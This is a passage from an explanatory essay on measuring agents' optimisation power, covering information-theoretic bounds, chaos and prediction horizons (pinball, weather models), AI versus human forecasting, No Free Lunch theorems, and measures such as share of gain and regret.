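The minimum can be well below the amount of information the action actually carries. If a wrong entry in the five-bit example leaves the computer's string unchanged, B is now 1 bit. A blind agent achieves this by always entering 11111 when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. If all 32 strings are equally likely, an agent that sees the first four bits, copies them, and always enters 1 as the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. This reduction of 2.17 bits exceeds B by 1.17, so the agent's action must carry at least 1.17 bits of information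 about the string. It actually carries 4.

A better choice of test gives a bound closer to the amount the agent observed. If every starting string ends in 1 and the agent reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, the test proves that it observed at least 3 bits. In the version where wrong entries scramble the string, B is 0, so the same test proves that it observed all 4. An experimenter can therefore get a tighter bound on how much an agent observes by choosing a domain where acting blindly works badly.

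### Replacing uncertainty with a goal

Entropy is a poor guide when there is an easy way to make the outcome predictable but useless. A 2026 forum post by a Dovetail research fellow gives an example in which rain and dry weather are equally likely. The outcome is a success if the agent goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather, and a failure otherwise. An agent that always succeeds must know the weather. But the outcome is just as predictable for an agent that always stays at home, because it always fails. B is therefore so large that the Touchette–Lloyd theorem can't show that the successful agent observed anything.

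*Proof Explained* suggested using expected utility instead of entropy, but the obvious version is useless. B would again be the best result a blind agent could get from any starting probabilities. The blind agent could then start in the state that offers the largest gain and take the right action for that state. In the password example, the correct password could be the one the agent happens to enter. No sighted agent can gain more than that, so the inequality could never show that an agent had observed anything.

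The 2026 post describes a goal as a set of desired probabilities for the outcomes in each state. The agent's *loss*, L, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence D(goal‖actual) between those probabilities and the ones it achieves. There must be finitely many states, actions and outcomes. The main result has the form

I(X;C) ≥ L_blind − L − a correction

L_blind is the lowest loss a blind agent can achieve from the *actual* starting probabilities, so it avoids the problem with B. The correction disappears if the agent meets its goal perfectly. In the umbrella example, the best blind agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

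A blind agent can take each action as often overall as a perfect agent does, but without regard to the state. The divergence between the two agents' outcomes is at most the average divergence between their choices of action, which equals the mutual information between the perfect agent's actions and the state. Since the perfect agent's outcomes match the goal, the blind agent's loss is at most this mutual information. The best blind agent does at least as well.

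The baseline agent may also see part of what the full agent sees, in which case the inequality gives a minimum for the extra information the full agent uses. The post includes a step-by-step procedure for calculating the baseline's lowest loss. The procedure works if every outcome the goal calls for can be achieved, with some probability, in the state concerned.

Unlike entropy reduction, this approach can handle goals that require unpredictability. A poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit a player who always plays such a hand the same way.

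Its main weakness is the way it counts failures. An agent that always takes the umbrella is suitably equipped half the time, like the one that tosses a coin. But it never succeeds in dry weather, so its loss is infinite. An infinite loss makes sense for an agent that must be able to succeed in every state, but not for an owner who only cares how often it succeeds overall. The correction also weakens the result for imperfect agents, which include nearly all real ones. The author acknowledges significant help from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the proofs, so the general result needs checking more than the short argument for perfect agents does.

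An agent also needs to know what its actions do, and neither inequality measures that knowledge. An agent that sees both lamps but doesn't know which switch controls which may still fail. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about a domain's rules. Suppose a domain has n states and m actions, and an observer initially treats all possible rules for moving between states as equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the rules, for any reward that isn't the same everywhere. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

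The figure equals the logarithm of the number of policies because, when nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, each of the mⁿ policies is equally likely to be the best one. Real domains seldom meet this condition, and an observer who already knows something about the rules would learn less. The result does not show that the agent discovered the rules itself, since a designer who knew them could have written the policy.

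## Steering systems that cannot be predicted far ahead

An agent may know the rules of a domain exactly and still be unable to foresee where its actions will lead. In a *chaotic* system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially, so a measurement error too small to notice eventually ruins the forecast. Even if the rules fix the whole future, nobody can measure the present precisely enough to predict far ahead.

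### The prediction horizon

Let d be the error in measuring the starting state, and L the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. While the error is still small, its size after time t is

error = d × e^(Lt)

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches D. Setting the error equal to D and solving for t gives the *prediction horizon*:

t = (1/L) ln(D/d)

An instrument a thousand times as precise reduces d to d/1,000. Since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, this adds 6.9/L to the horizon, about the time errors take to double ten times. If errors double every day, the better instrument adds ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. Halving L would double the horizon, but L is a property of the domain, so an agent can't change it by thinking harder.

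### The argument from pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses this growth of errors to argue that some skills have a ceiling for any intelligence. It simplifies the pinball table to three disks of radius R, a distance s apart. The ball moves without friction and bounces off the disks perfectly. The player launches it once and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

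Imagine two launches on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart.

1. The two balls hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R.
2. A bounce doubles that angle, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have travelled the distance s to the next disk, they are at least 2sd/R apart.

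With R = 2 cm and s = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball might hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. The horizon formula gives the same answer with L = ln 5 per bounce and D = 2 cm:

| Error at launch | Horizon (bounces) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
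| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

The calculation overstates how far ahead the player can predict, because it ignores the difference in direction that the balls carry over from earlier bounces. For a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, including that difference raises the factor from 5 to about 6.9 and cuts the last horizon to ten bounces.

Heninger is less convincing when he says that quantum mechanics rules out anything finer than atomic precision. For an 80-gram steel ball, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times finer. But this hardly affects his conclusion, because the extra precision would extend the horizon only from 12 bounces to 22, and air and heat would disturb the ball long before then.

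The limit also applies to optimisation power. Hitting one chosen atom-wide slot scores 27.6 bits against a baseline of launches spread evenly over 2 cm. Each further bounce requires the launch to be five times as precise, which adds 2.3 bits.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) extend the argument to other domains in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. By a superintelligence they mean an agent with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They say such an agent could have little room to outdo people at tasks that are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do them well. They argue that chaos puts many predictions in the second group, which would make the ability to predict, and any plan that relied on it, less useful.

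In simple chaotic systems, we can still predict how often each kind of state will occur, as we do for weather using climate records. In more complicated ones, even those frequencies may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

### A player with flippers

Real pinball players can hit the ball again after launching it. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and repeat. He takes this as support for his view, since these players score by avoiding the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic.

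Critics in the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought skilled play refuted its argument. One wrote that control usually looks like avoiding situations one can't handle. Another quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. If so, the prediction horizon of 12 bounces doesn't limit their scores in practice.

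Both sides are right about the game they have in mind. Heninger's limit applies to a player who can act only at launch, but a player with flippers is in a different domain, because each catch replaces the accumulated error with a small new one. Heninger wrongly concludes that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well. One commenter gives the counterexample of an agent with two options, one leading to complete chaos and the other to the highest possible reward. The agent can do perfectly by choosing the second, without predicting anything about the chaos.

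Commenters also suggested adding flippers, dragging the ball around with an electromagnet, or opening the machine and changing the score. These would raise the score, but whether they count depends on which actions are allowed in the domain as defined. Forbidding them is reasonable when measuring skill at pinball, but an assessment of what an agent could do to a real machine has to include them.

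*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented planning, people could not plan either, and they evidently do. This works against the sweeping version of the argument from chaos, but Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks allow performance well above human level. The post's better point is that they would need to show that people have already found most of the regularity in the world, and the growth of errors in a pinball machine is not evidence of that.

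### Small pushes at the right moment

A chaotic system keeps passing close to states or cycles that would repeat for ever, but never stays near them because they are unstable. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a system near one of them with very small adjustments. The controller waits until the system comes close, then nudges it back each time it starts to drift away.

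In one simple example, each step replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But any small deviation from 0.75 roughly doubles at every step, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in seven steps.

Now suppose an agent measures x at each step and changes the multiplier slightly. When x is above 0.75 by a small amount u, the agent uses 4 + 10.7u instead of 4, and when x is below 0.75 it lowers the multiplier by the same rule. At x = 0.76 the multiplier becomes 4.107, and the next value is 0.749 instead of the 0.730 that a multiplier of 4 would give.

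If each measurement may be off by up to 0.001, the agent can keep x within about 0.002 of 0.75 for as long as it continues steering. Without intervention, x comes within 0.01 of 0.75 about once every 68 steps, so the agent seldom has to wait long before it can take over. The agent then knows that x will be near 0.75 in a hundred steps if it keeps steering, although it couldn't forecast x that far ahead without intervening.

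Van Nostrand and Altair, in *Quick Look Applications of Chaos Theory*, checked the applications of chaos theory that books and articles usually list and found that most had never come into wide use. The theory can also be useful for ruling out solutions. *Applications of Chaos* (2024) gives the example of an engineer who has to explain to a manager why a proposed solution can't work.

### What control needs

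A forecast needs one very precise look at the system. Control can manage with poor measurements, but it has other requirements.

The agent must react in time. Suppose it can correct an error of at most P, and each observation leaves an error of d. After a delay of t, the error has grown to d × e^(Lt), so the delay must be less than

(1/L) ln(P/d)

This is the horizon formula with the largest correctable error in place of the largest tolerable one. The agent only has to predict as far ahead as its next correction. In the pinball discussion, a commenter described speed, quality of prediction and strength of intervention as substitutes for one another, and the formula shows how much of one makes up for less of another. Either pushes ten times as strong or measurements ten times as precise allow an extra delay of 2.3/L. The commenter's example was a fusion reactor, where fast controllers have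 to keep correcting the hot gas, which would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

An agent steering such a system must also keep observing it. Errors that grow at rate L add L/ln 2 bits of uncertainty per unit of time, or 2.3 bits per bounce in Heninger's game. If the agent's actions can't reduce uncertainty without observation, the Touchette–Lloyd bound implies that it needs at least that much new information to stop its uncertainty from growing. Some systems can be controlled without observation. For example, shaking the pivot of a pendulum fast enough will hold the pendulum upright, even if nobody measures its position.

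The agent needs to know what its pushes do, at least near the state it wants to maintain. The goal must also be one that the available pushes can sustain. The agent in the example can hold x near 0.75, but it couldn't hold x at 0.3 with small changes to the multiplier, because 0.3 goes to 0.84 at the next step.

A commenter on the pinball post reasoned that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap somewhere else could stop one. That may be true, but choosing the right flap months ahead would require forecasting the weather both with and without it. Tiny pushes are useful to an agent only if it can predict their effects or push again. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* described intelligence as funnelling probability towards intended results. In a chaotic system, this usually requires the agent to keep observing and adjusting, because if it stops for longer than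 the prediction horizon, it loses its influence over which state the system ends up in.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

People can observe the weather in detail but can barely influence it, so the prediction horizon matters more for weather than for pinball. The horizon is usually estimated at about two weeks. That estimate goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled in five days.

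The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the horizon formula suggests, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, half as long to spread from the next size down to the medium-sized ones, and so on. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds ten days. Better instruments could then never push the horizon beyond ten days, whereas the formula with a constant L allows any horizon if d is small enough. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect.

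Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past weather instead of from the equations of physics. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they did the following:

1. They started GraphCast from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and compared its forecast with what ERA5 showed for the following days.
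2. They calculated how each number in the starting state affected the forecast's error, and adjusted the starting state to reduce it.
3. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods, up to 14 days.

For 61 of the starting times they continued up to 32 days, using numbers with more digits, because longer periods required increasingly fine adjustments.

At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than ordinary ones, and 77% less in the worst case. In the longer runs, the adjusted forecasts were as accurate at 15 days as the ordinary ones at five. They met the usual standard of practical usefulness until day 27.5 and still showed some skill at day 33.

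Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because each adjustment to the starting state used the weather that the forecast was then supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim say so, and claim only that such starting states exist. They define the limit of predictability as the time after which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error, whereas most earlier work defines it as the time after which two nearly identical atmospheres have become unrelated.

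The adjustments could have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in ERA5. The researchers tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather. Its error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of the benefit carried over but most did not. The models take different inputs, which may account for part of the gap.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, looked further into this with 36 starting times from 2017. They adjusted either the starting state, GraphCast itself, or both:

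| What they adjusted | Error removed over ten days |
|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, separately for each day | 87% |

Changing the model works nearly as well as changing the starting state, so a large improvement doesn't show that the original starting state was wrong. In another test, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The new starting states removed 31% of GraphCast's error instead of 79%, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Vonich and Hakim now say their earlier reading of the 30-day result is uncertain because of possible overfitting, meaning adjustments that match one stretch of weather without correcting a real error.

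Another reason for caution comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, in which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that learned weather models lack the rapid growth of very small errors. They traced this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one with one-hour steps for only 2.0, but the growth of small errors in the one-hour version was much closer to that in physical models. In a simpler artificial system, errors in a model trained without the small scales grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

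A forecaster can therefore benefit from leaving out detail and using the average effect of small processes instead of following each one. It also means that we can't infer how fast errors grow in the atmosphere from their slow growth inside GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of GraphCast, which is easiest to explain if large weather patterns are predictable for that long. That would be strong evidence if they had found the starting states without using the later weather. But they did use it, and they had millions of numbers to adjust for each forecast, so the result leaves open whether the two-week limit is wrong.

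In practice the horizon remains close to two weeks. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine learned models for a year each. Such models do well up to about 15 days, but over longer periods many become unstable, drift or lose the seasons. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) instead trains a model on 10,000 years of simulated weather to make a long-range forecast in one step. The model forecasts several weeks ahead about as well as the leading European system. Skill at that range depends on slow climate processes, so it is possible even if nobody can predict individual storms that far ahead.

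### Is there room above skilled human forecasters?

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would also make people harder to manipulate. They admit this is unsettled. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody has shown that small differences in neural activity grow large enough to change what a person decides, let alone the result of an election.

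In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion without relying on chaos. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Computers far surpassed humans at chess because human limits matter so much there. In forecasting, they argued, most of the remaining error comes from the randomness of events, and skilled people are already close to the lowest error possible.

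Forecasters usually measure error with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the available information makes an event p likely, the expected score for a forecast of f is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The expected squared error of a probability forecast has two parts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the first irreducible. For an event that is 90% likely, it is 0.09, and no forecaster with the same information can expect a lower total error. The second part is the forecaster's own error.

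Nobody can observe p, the true probability of an event, so the irreducible part of a forecaster's error is unknown. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasters, on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081, and the best language model then listed scored 0.101. The institute adjusted both scores for question difficulty because the people and the model had not answered exactly the same questions. The superforecasters' score is compatible with an irreducible part of 0.075, which would mean they had almost reached the limit, and also with one of 0.03, which would mean most of their error was avoidable.

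That summer, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. The tournament's 60 or so questions were too few to separate strong forecasters reliably. If two forecasters' true average scores differ by 0.02, and the gap between their scores on a single question typically varies by 0.15, it would take about 440 questions to detect the difference four times out of five.

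These results show AI systems approaching the best human forecasters, but they don't establish a ceiling above them. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the gap of 0.02 is no guide to how the two compare today. Even a tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than skilled people. To refute that prediction, a system would have to clearly beat teams of trained forecasters on hundreds of questions about future events. That would prove that people had been further from the limit than they thought, but it wouldn't show where the limit is, just as Leela's wins at rook odds set only a lower bound on what an engine can achieve.

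The argument is weakest where it treats irreducible error as a fixed property of events, because the probability p depends on what the forecaster knows. If public information makes an election a toss-up, the irreducible part of the Brier score is 0.25 for everyone who has only that information, but 0.09 for someone with a private poll that puts one candidate's chances at 90%. A roulette wheel is likewise more predictable for a gambler who times the ball. An AI system that reads more, or reads it sooner, could therefore forecast better than people even if they already made the best possible use of what they knew. Its advantage would depend on how much useful information people currently miss, and researchers can't measure that by comparing Brier scores unless they also record what information each forecaster had.

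## Comparing agents and domains

Equal scores in two domains don't show equal ability. A simple routine can score 10 bits in seconds in one domain, while the same score can take years of work in another. Ten bits may also be the maximum possible in one domain and only a small fraction of the maximum in another.

Measuring optimisation in bits gives a shared unit for comparing agents and domains, which utilities lack. However, bits measure only how rare a result is, and rarity is just one of the things that make a result hard to achieve. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post from October 2008, Yudkowsky argues for bits because they let us ask how rare 80-unit results are without presuming that 80 units of output are twice as good as 40.

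### One hill or many

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a landscape in which the agent prefers higher ground. If a landscape with one hill and a landscape with many peaks are the same size, a random choice is equally unlikely to hit the highest point in either, so reaching it gets the same score in both. Yet finding the highest of many peaks seems to take more power than climbing a single hill.

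Suppose there are 1,024 positions in a row, all at different heights, and an agent can measure the height of any of them. It scores 10 bits for finding the highest one. If the row forms a single hill, the agent can measure two neighbouring positions in the middle to learn which side the summit is on, and so rule out half the row. Ten such comparisons, or 20 measurements, are enough to find the summit. If the heights are shuffled, the agent learns nothing about nearby positions from a measurement, and it needs 512.5 measurements on average. An agent that just steps to the higher neighbour until it can climb no further always reaches the top of the single hill. In the shuffled row, a third of the positions are peaks where it would stop, and it averages about 3 bits.

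Yudkowsky replied that the commenter was trying to measure effort, while he wanted only to count outcomes. How hard a landscape is to search depends on the searcher. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he adds that no search space is easy in an absolute sense, unless the standard is random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a human can work out from the slope and its curvature where to jump. Even the shuffled row is trivial for an agent that has a list of the positions in order of height.

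### Testing the reply on digits and songs

In the first section's example of two tasks with ten million binary digits, making all the digits the same scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two strings qualify. (Yudkowsky refers to alternating digits in his reply, which would also leave two strings.) The commenter supposed that millions of times as many strings would play as a pleasant song. A million times as many would lower the score by only 20 bits, so the song task, though harder, would score slightly lower.

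A formula that appears in Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, confirms Yudkowsky's claim that the digits are harder for a searcher that learns only whether each string passes. If n of N possibilities are acceptable, a search that never repeats itself needs on average

(N + 1) / (n + 1) tries

With two acceptable strings, this searcher needs an average of about a third of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries. With a million times as many acceptable strings, the average is about 670,000 times smaller. The score in bits is within one bit of the logarithm of the average number of tries, so it measures difficulty for this searcher very well.

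Another commenter objected that the digits become far easier to find than the song if the searcher receives a grade instead of a pass or fail, and can learn from each grade. Suppose the grade is the number of neighbouring pairs that differ. The searcher starts with any string, flips every digit from the second onwards, and keeps the change if the grade improves. It then does the same from the third digit onwards, and so on. Each flip affects only one pair, so ten million tests are enough. Grades would help much less with the song, because nearly every random string sounds like noise and would get the same lowest grade.

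But grades help only a searcher that can make the right kind of change. A searcher that flips one digit at a time and keeps only improvements gets stuck at a string such as 000111, where no single flip reduces the number of adjacent pairs that differ. This supports Yudkowsky's point that difficulty depends on the searcher. However, his score measures difficulty for an unusually poor searcher, and most real problems offer better clues than pass or fail.

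A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two tasks. The first is subtraction, which means finding the y that makes x + y equal a given number. The second is to make a logical formula true by choosing whether each of its variables is true or false. If one answer in 2¹⁰⁰ is correct in each case, both tasks score 100 bits. A pocket calculator can do the first, but nobody knows a fast method for the second that works for every formula. The commenter concluded that a measure is not very useful if it gives the calculator the same score as a machine that could solve any such formula quickly.

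The gap between the two tasks exists for every known algorithm, so Yudkowsky's explanation for the digits, that a human sees the pattern at once, doesn't work here. The score still correctly measures how rare the answers are, but it leaves out what makes the second machine remarkable.

### No free lunch

The commenter who used the hills example suggested scoring each searcher by its average over a whole class of landscapes. The agent that gets stuck on small peaks would then score lower. Whether this works depends on the class. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that every searcher has the same average if the class contains every possible landscape and all of them are equally likely.

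The theorem assumes a finite number of positions and possible heights. A searcher chooses each new position based on what it has measured so far, and never measures the same position twice. Its performance can be any quantity that depends only on the sequence of heights it has found, such as the highest so far, so computing time doesn't count. Under these conditions, a searcher that tries to go downhill finds high ground as quickly, on average, as one that tries to climb.

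When all landscapes are equally likely, the heights an agent has already seen contain no information about the rest. For example, three positions with heights of 0 or 1 make eight possible landscapes. If the agent measures the first position and finds a 1, four landscapes remain. The second position has height 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so it makes no difference which the agent measures next.

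Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he uses equal probabilities as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about real problems. Igel and Toussaint show that all searchers tie under every measure of performance exactly when shuffling a landscape's heights among its positions never changes its probability. A class of equally likely landscapes meets this condition only if it includes every shuffled version of each member. The class of landscapes with a single hill does not, because shuffling can destroy the hill. Limiting how steep a landscape can be, or how many local low points it can have, generally breaks the condition too. With four positions and two heights, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes satisfy it, and the proportion shrinks very quickly as the landscapes grow. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014)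 finds that no-free-lunch theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on certain sets of binary functions, and presents this as a challenge to the universality of the No Free Lunch theorem. Experimental results can't refute the theorem, because it has been proved. The differences are consistent with it if a set lacks some of the shuffled versions of its functions. Otherwise, they must come from breaking another of the theorem's assumptions, for example by measuring positions twice or weighting the functions unequally.

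Wolpert and Macready point out that someone must know what structure a problem has and build it into the search. Knowing only that real problems have structure isn't enough to choose an algorithm. The agent that halves the row relies on the row having only one summit, and it would usually fail in the shuffled row. Wolpert says an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it is used on. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) have presumably produced algorithms that suit the routes researchers care about.

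Equal averages can also hide the fact that one algorithm beats another by a wide margin on a few problems and loses narrowly on many. Anyone who has to avoid disasters would want to know which algorithm has the occasional large losses.

The theorem implies that success in some domains is not, by itself, a reason to expect success in others. Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists. One picks the prediction method that did best on test data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the second scientist predicts new cases as well as the first. Hardly anyone would follow the second scientist, so people must be assuming that past tests resemble future cases, though nobody has managed to state that assumption formally. Someone who infers from an agent's chess results that it will be good at planning deliveries makes a similar assumption, and should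 say what the two domains have in common.

It might be more principled to give simple landscapes more weight than complicated ones. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) weight each function by the length of the shortest program that produces it, with each extra bit halving the weight. They prove that some searchers then do better than others, but that under weak assumptions no computable algorithm can do much better than random search. A landscape can be simple to describe and still hard to search. For example, if it is flat except for a single spike, nothing on the flat ground shows where the spike is.

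### The difficulty of a single problem

Yudkowsky suggested moving the question up a level and asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, turn a similar idea into a number. They define a problem's difficulty as

D = the smallest value of [length of program + log₂(running time)] over all programs that solve it

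The length is measured in bits and the time in steps. The two terms belong together because a program can trade one for the other. A program that already contains n bits of the answer can avoid a search through about 2ⁿ possibilities.

One example is to find the x between −1 and 1 that makes 3x² + x as large as possible, to within 0.001. The answer is 1, so a program that just prints "1" would be short and fast. To exclude lucky guesses, the program must also print a proof that a computer can check quickly. Trying all 2,000 or so points would provide a proof and add about 11 bits of running time. A little calculus gives a shorter one. The slope, 6x + 1, is zero only at x = −1/6, so the maximum must be there or at one end of the range. The function equals −1/12 at x = −1/6, 2 at x = −1 and 4 at x = 1.

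Because exhaustive search is always available, D can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates by more than a fixed amount, as long as listing and checking them takes little computation. For a problem with one best answer, that logarithm is also the score in bits under a uniform count. A high score therefore shows only how difficult a problem could be. If we extend the definition to the digits, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print ten million zeros in about ten million steps. The running time adds only 23 bits, so the difficulty is a few hundred bits, although the score is nearly ten million. D is undefined for the song until somebody writes a precise test for pleasantness.

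D separates easy problems from hard ones much better than a count of outcomes does, but it has little use in everyday measurement. Alpcan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out computing resources such as parallel machines, and that nobody has yet developed practical ways to estimate it. The definition also assumes that the solver can read the formula it has to maximise, whereas an agent on an unknown hill can only take measurements.

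A simpler check is to compare the agent with random search. Wolpert and Macready say it is hard to argue that an algorithm suits a problem if it does no better than random search. On a long list of equally likely outcomes, the best of m random tries scores about log₂ m + 0.8 bits on average, if m is small compared with the length of the list. In the row of 1,024 positions, 20 random measurements give about 5 bits. The agent that halves the row gets 10 bits from the same number of measurements, about 5 bits more than random search. An agent that measures every position also gets 10 bits, but random search would get the same score with 1,024 measurements.

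Dividing the score by the effort is less informative. Yudkowsky had once suggested doing this, but he later compared a mind that achieves 40 bits in a trillion operations with one that achieves 80 bits in two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second finds something a trillion times rarer with only twice as many operations. He concluded that he might only be able to say which of two minds does better with the same resources, which would leave some pairs unranked.

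### When there is little to gain

The machine in the first section, which vaporises a coin to stop it from landing heads, scores slightly less than 1 bit because a coin occasionally comes to rest on its edge or rolls down a drain. If that happens once in a thousand tosses, the chance of not getting heads is 50.05% without any help, so preventing heads scores 0.9986 bits. Someone who puts the coin in a pocket gets the same score. Nothing the machine could do would raise its score, so the score can't show the difference between the two.

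The low score is correct because the goal required very little, but it doesn't show that the machine is weak. One would have to give the machine a harder goal to learn what it can do. Adding more coins doesn't help, because pocketing a hundred coins scores almost 100 bits without requiring any more skill.

A domain can also allow many more bits of optimisation while leaving little value to gain. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* imagined a task where every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. Armstrong had worried that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better. The commenters replied that in such a case the domain has little value left to gain.

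### The share of the available gain

The most direct correction is to divide the agent's gain by the largest gain that anyone could make:

share = (achieved − baseline) / (best − baseline)

An agent's share of the available gain is (agent − baseline) / (best − baseline), where all three terms are expected utilities and "best" is the ceiling. An agent that only matches the baseline gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than the baseline gets a negative share. In one-pack blackjack, if the baseline is a beginner's average result of −4.1% of the stake and the ceiling is an optimal player's +2.0%, someone who breaks even gets 4.1/6.1, or 67%, of the available gain. Changing the unit or zero point of the utilities doesn't change the share.

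The formula is undefined when the best result equals the baseline. In roulette, every bet loses the same fraction on average, so the share for a gambler who has to bet is 0/0. Calling it 0 would suggest that the gambler played badly, and calling it 1 would suggest perfect play. Neither value is right, because the domain offers nothing to measure.

The share of the available gain that a player achieves becomes unreliable when the best and random results are nearly equal. Suppose one slot machine returns 95.0% of the stake on average and another returns 95.1%. Choosing at random returns 95.05% on average, so always choosing the better machine gains only 0.05 percentage points. If luck shifts a player's measured return by one percentage point, the player's share of the available gain changes by 2,000 percentage points.

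A share also doesn't show how much there was to gain, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean more ability. The person who pockets the coin gets 100%, while someone who stops one turn short of solving a Rubik's Cube gets 93%. If we rank the cube's positions by the number of turns left, that person's final position is among the best 19 of 4.3 × 10¹⁹, which is worth 61.0 of the 65.2 available bits.

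The share of the available gain that an agent achieves also depends on the unit. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, getting X6 (the outcome worth 6) for certain achieves 71% of the available gain in utility but 48% of the available gain in average bits. Nobody knows the ceiling in chess, so one can only give a range for the share there. Using the best result so far as the ceiling would give the next record-holder more than 100%.

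### Regret

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best possible result:

regret = best − achieved

Regret remains defined when there is nothing to gain. A roulette player who must bet has zero regret per unit staked, which is correct because nobody could have chosen better. A player who breaks even at one-pack blackjack has a regret of 2.0% of the stake.

Zero regret isn't evidence of ability, however, because every player at that roulette table has it. Regret also doesn't depend on the baseline. A shortfall of 10 points is impressive if random play falls short by 1,000, but not if it also falls short by 10. And because regret is measured in the same units as utility, a shortfall in money can't be added to a shortfall in chess points without deciding how to convert one into the other.

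Regret also depends on what the best player is assumed to know, so this has to be specified. The same blackjack player's regret rises from 2% of the stake to about 100% when measured against the fictive player, who knows every card in advance, and nearly all of that regret is due to chance.

The share of the available gain that an agent achieves equals 1 minus the ratio of its regret to the available gain. Readers can calculate both regret and this share if a report states the baseline, the achieved result and the ceiling.

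### An average over all environments

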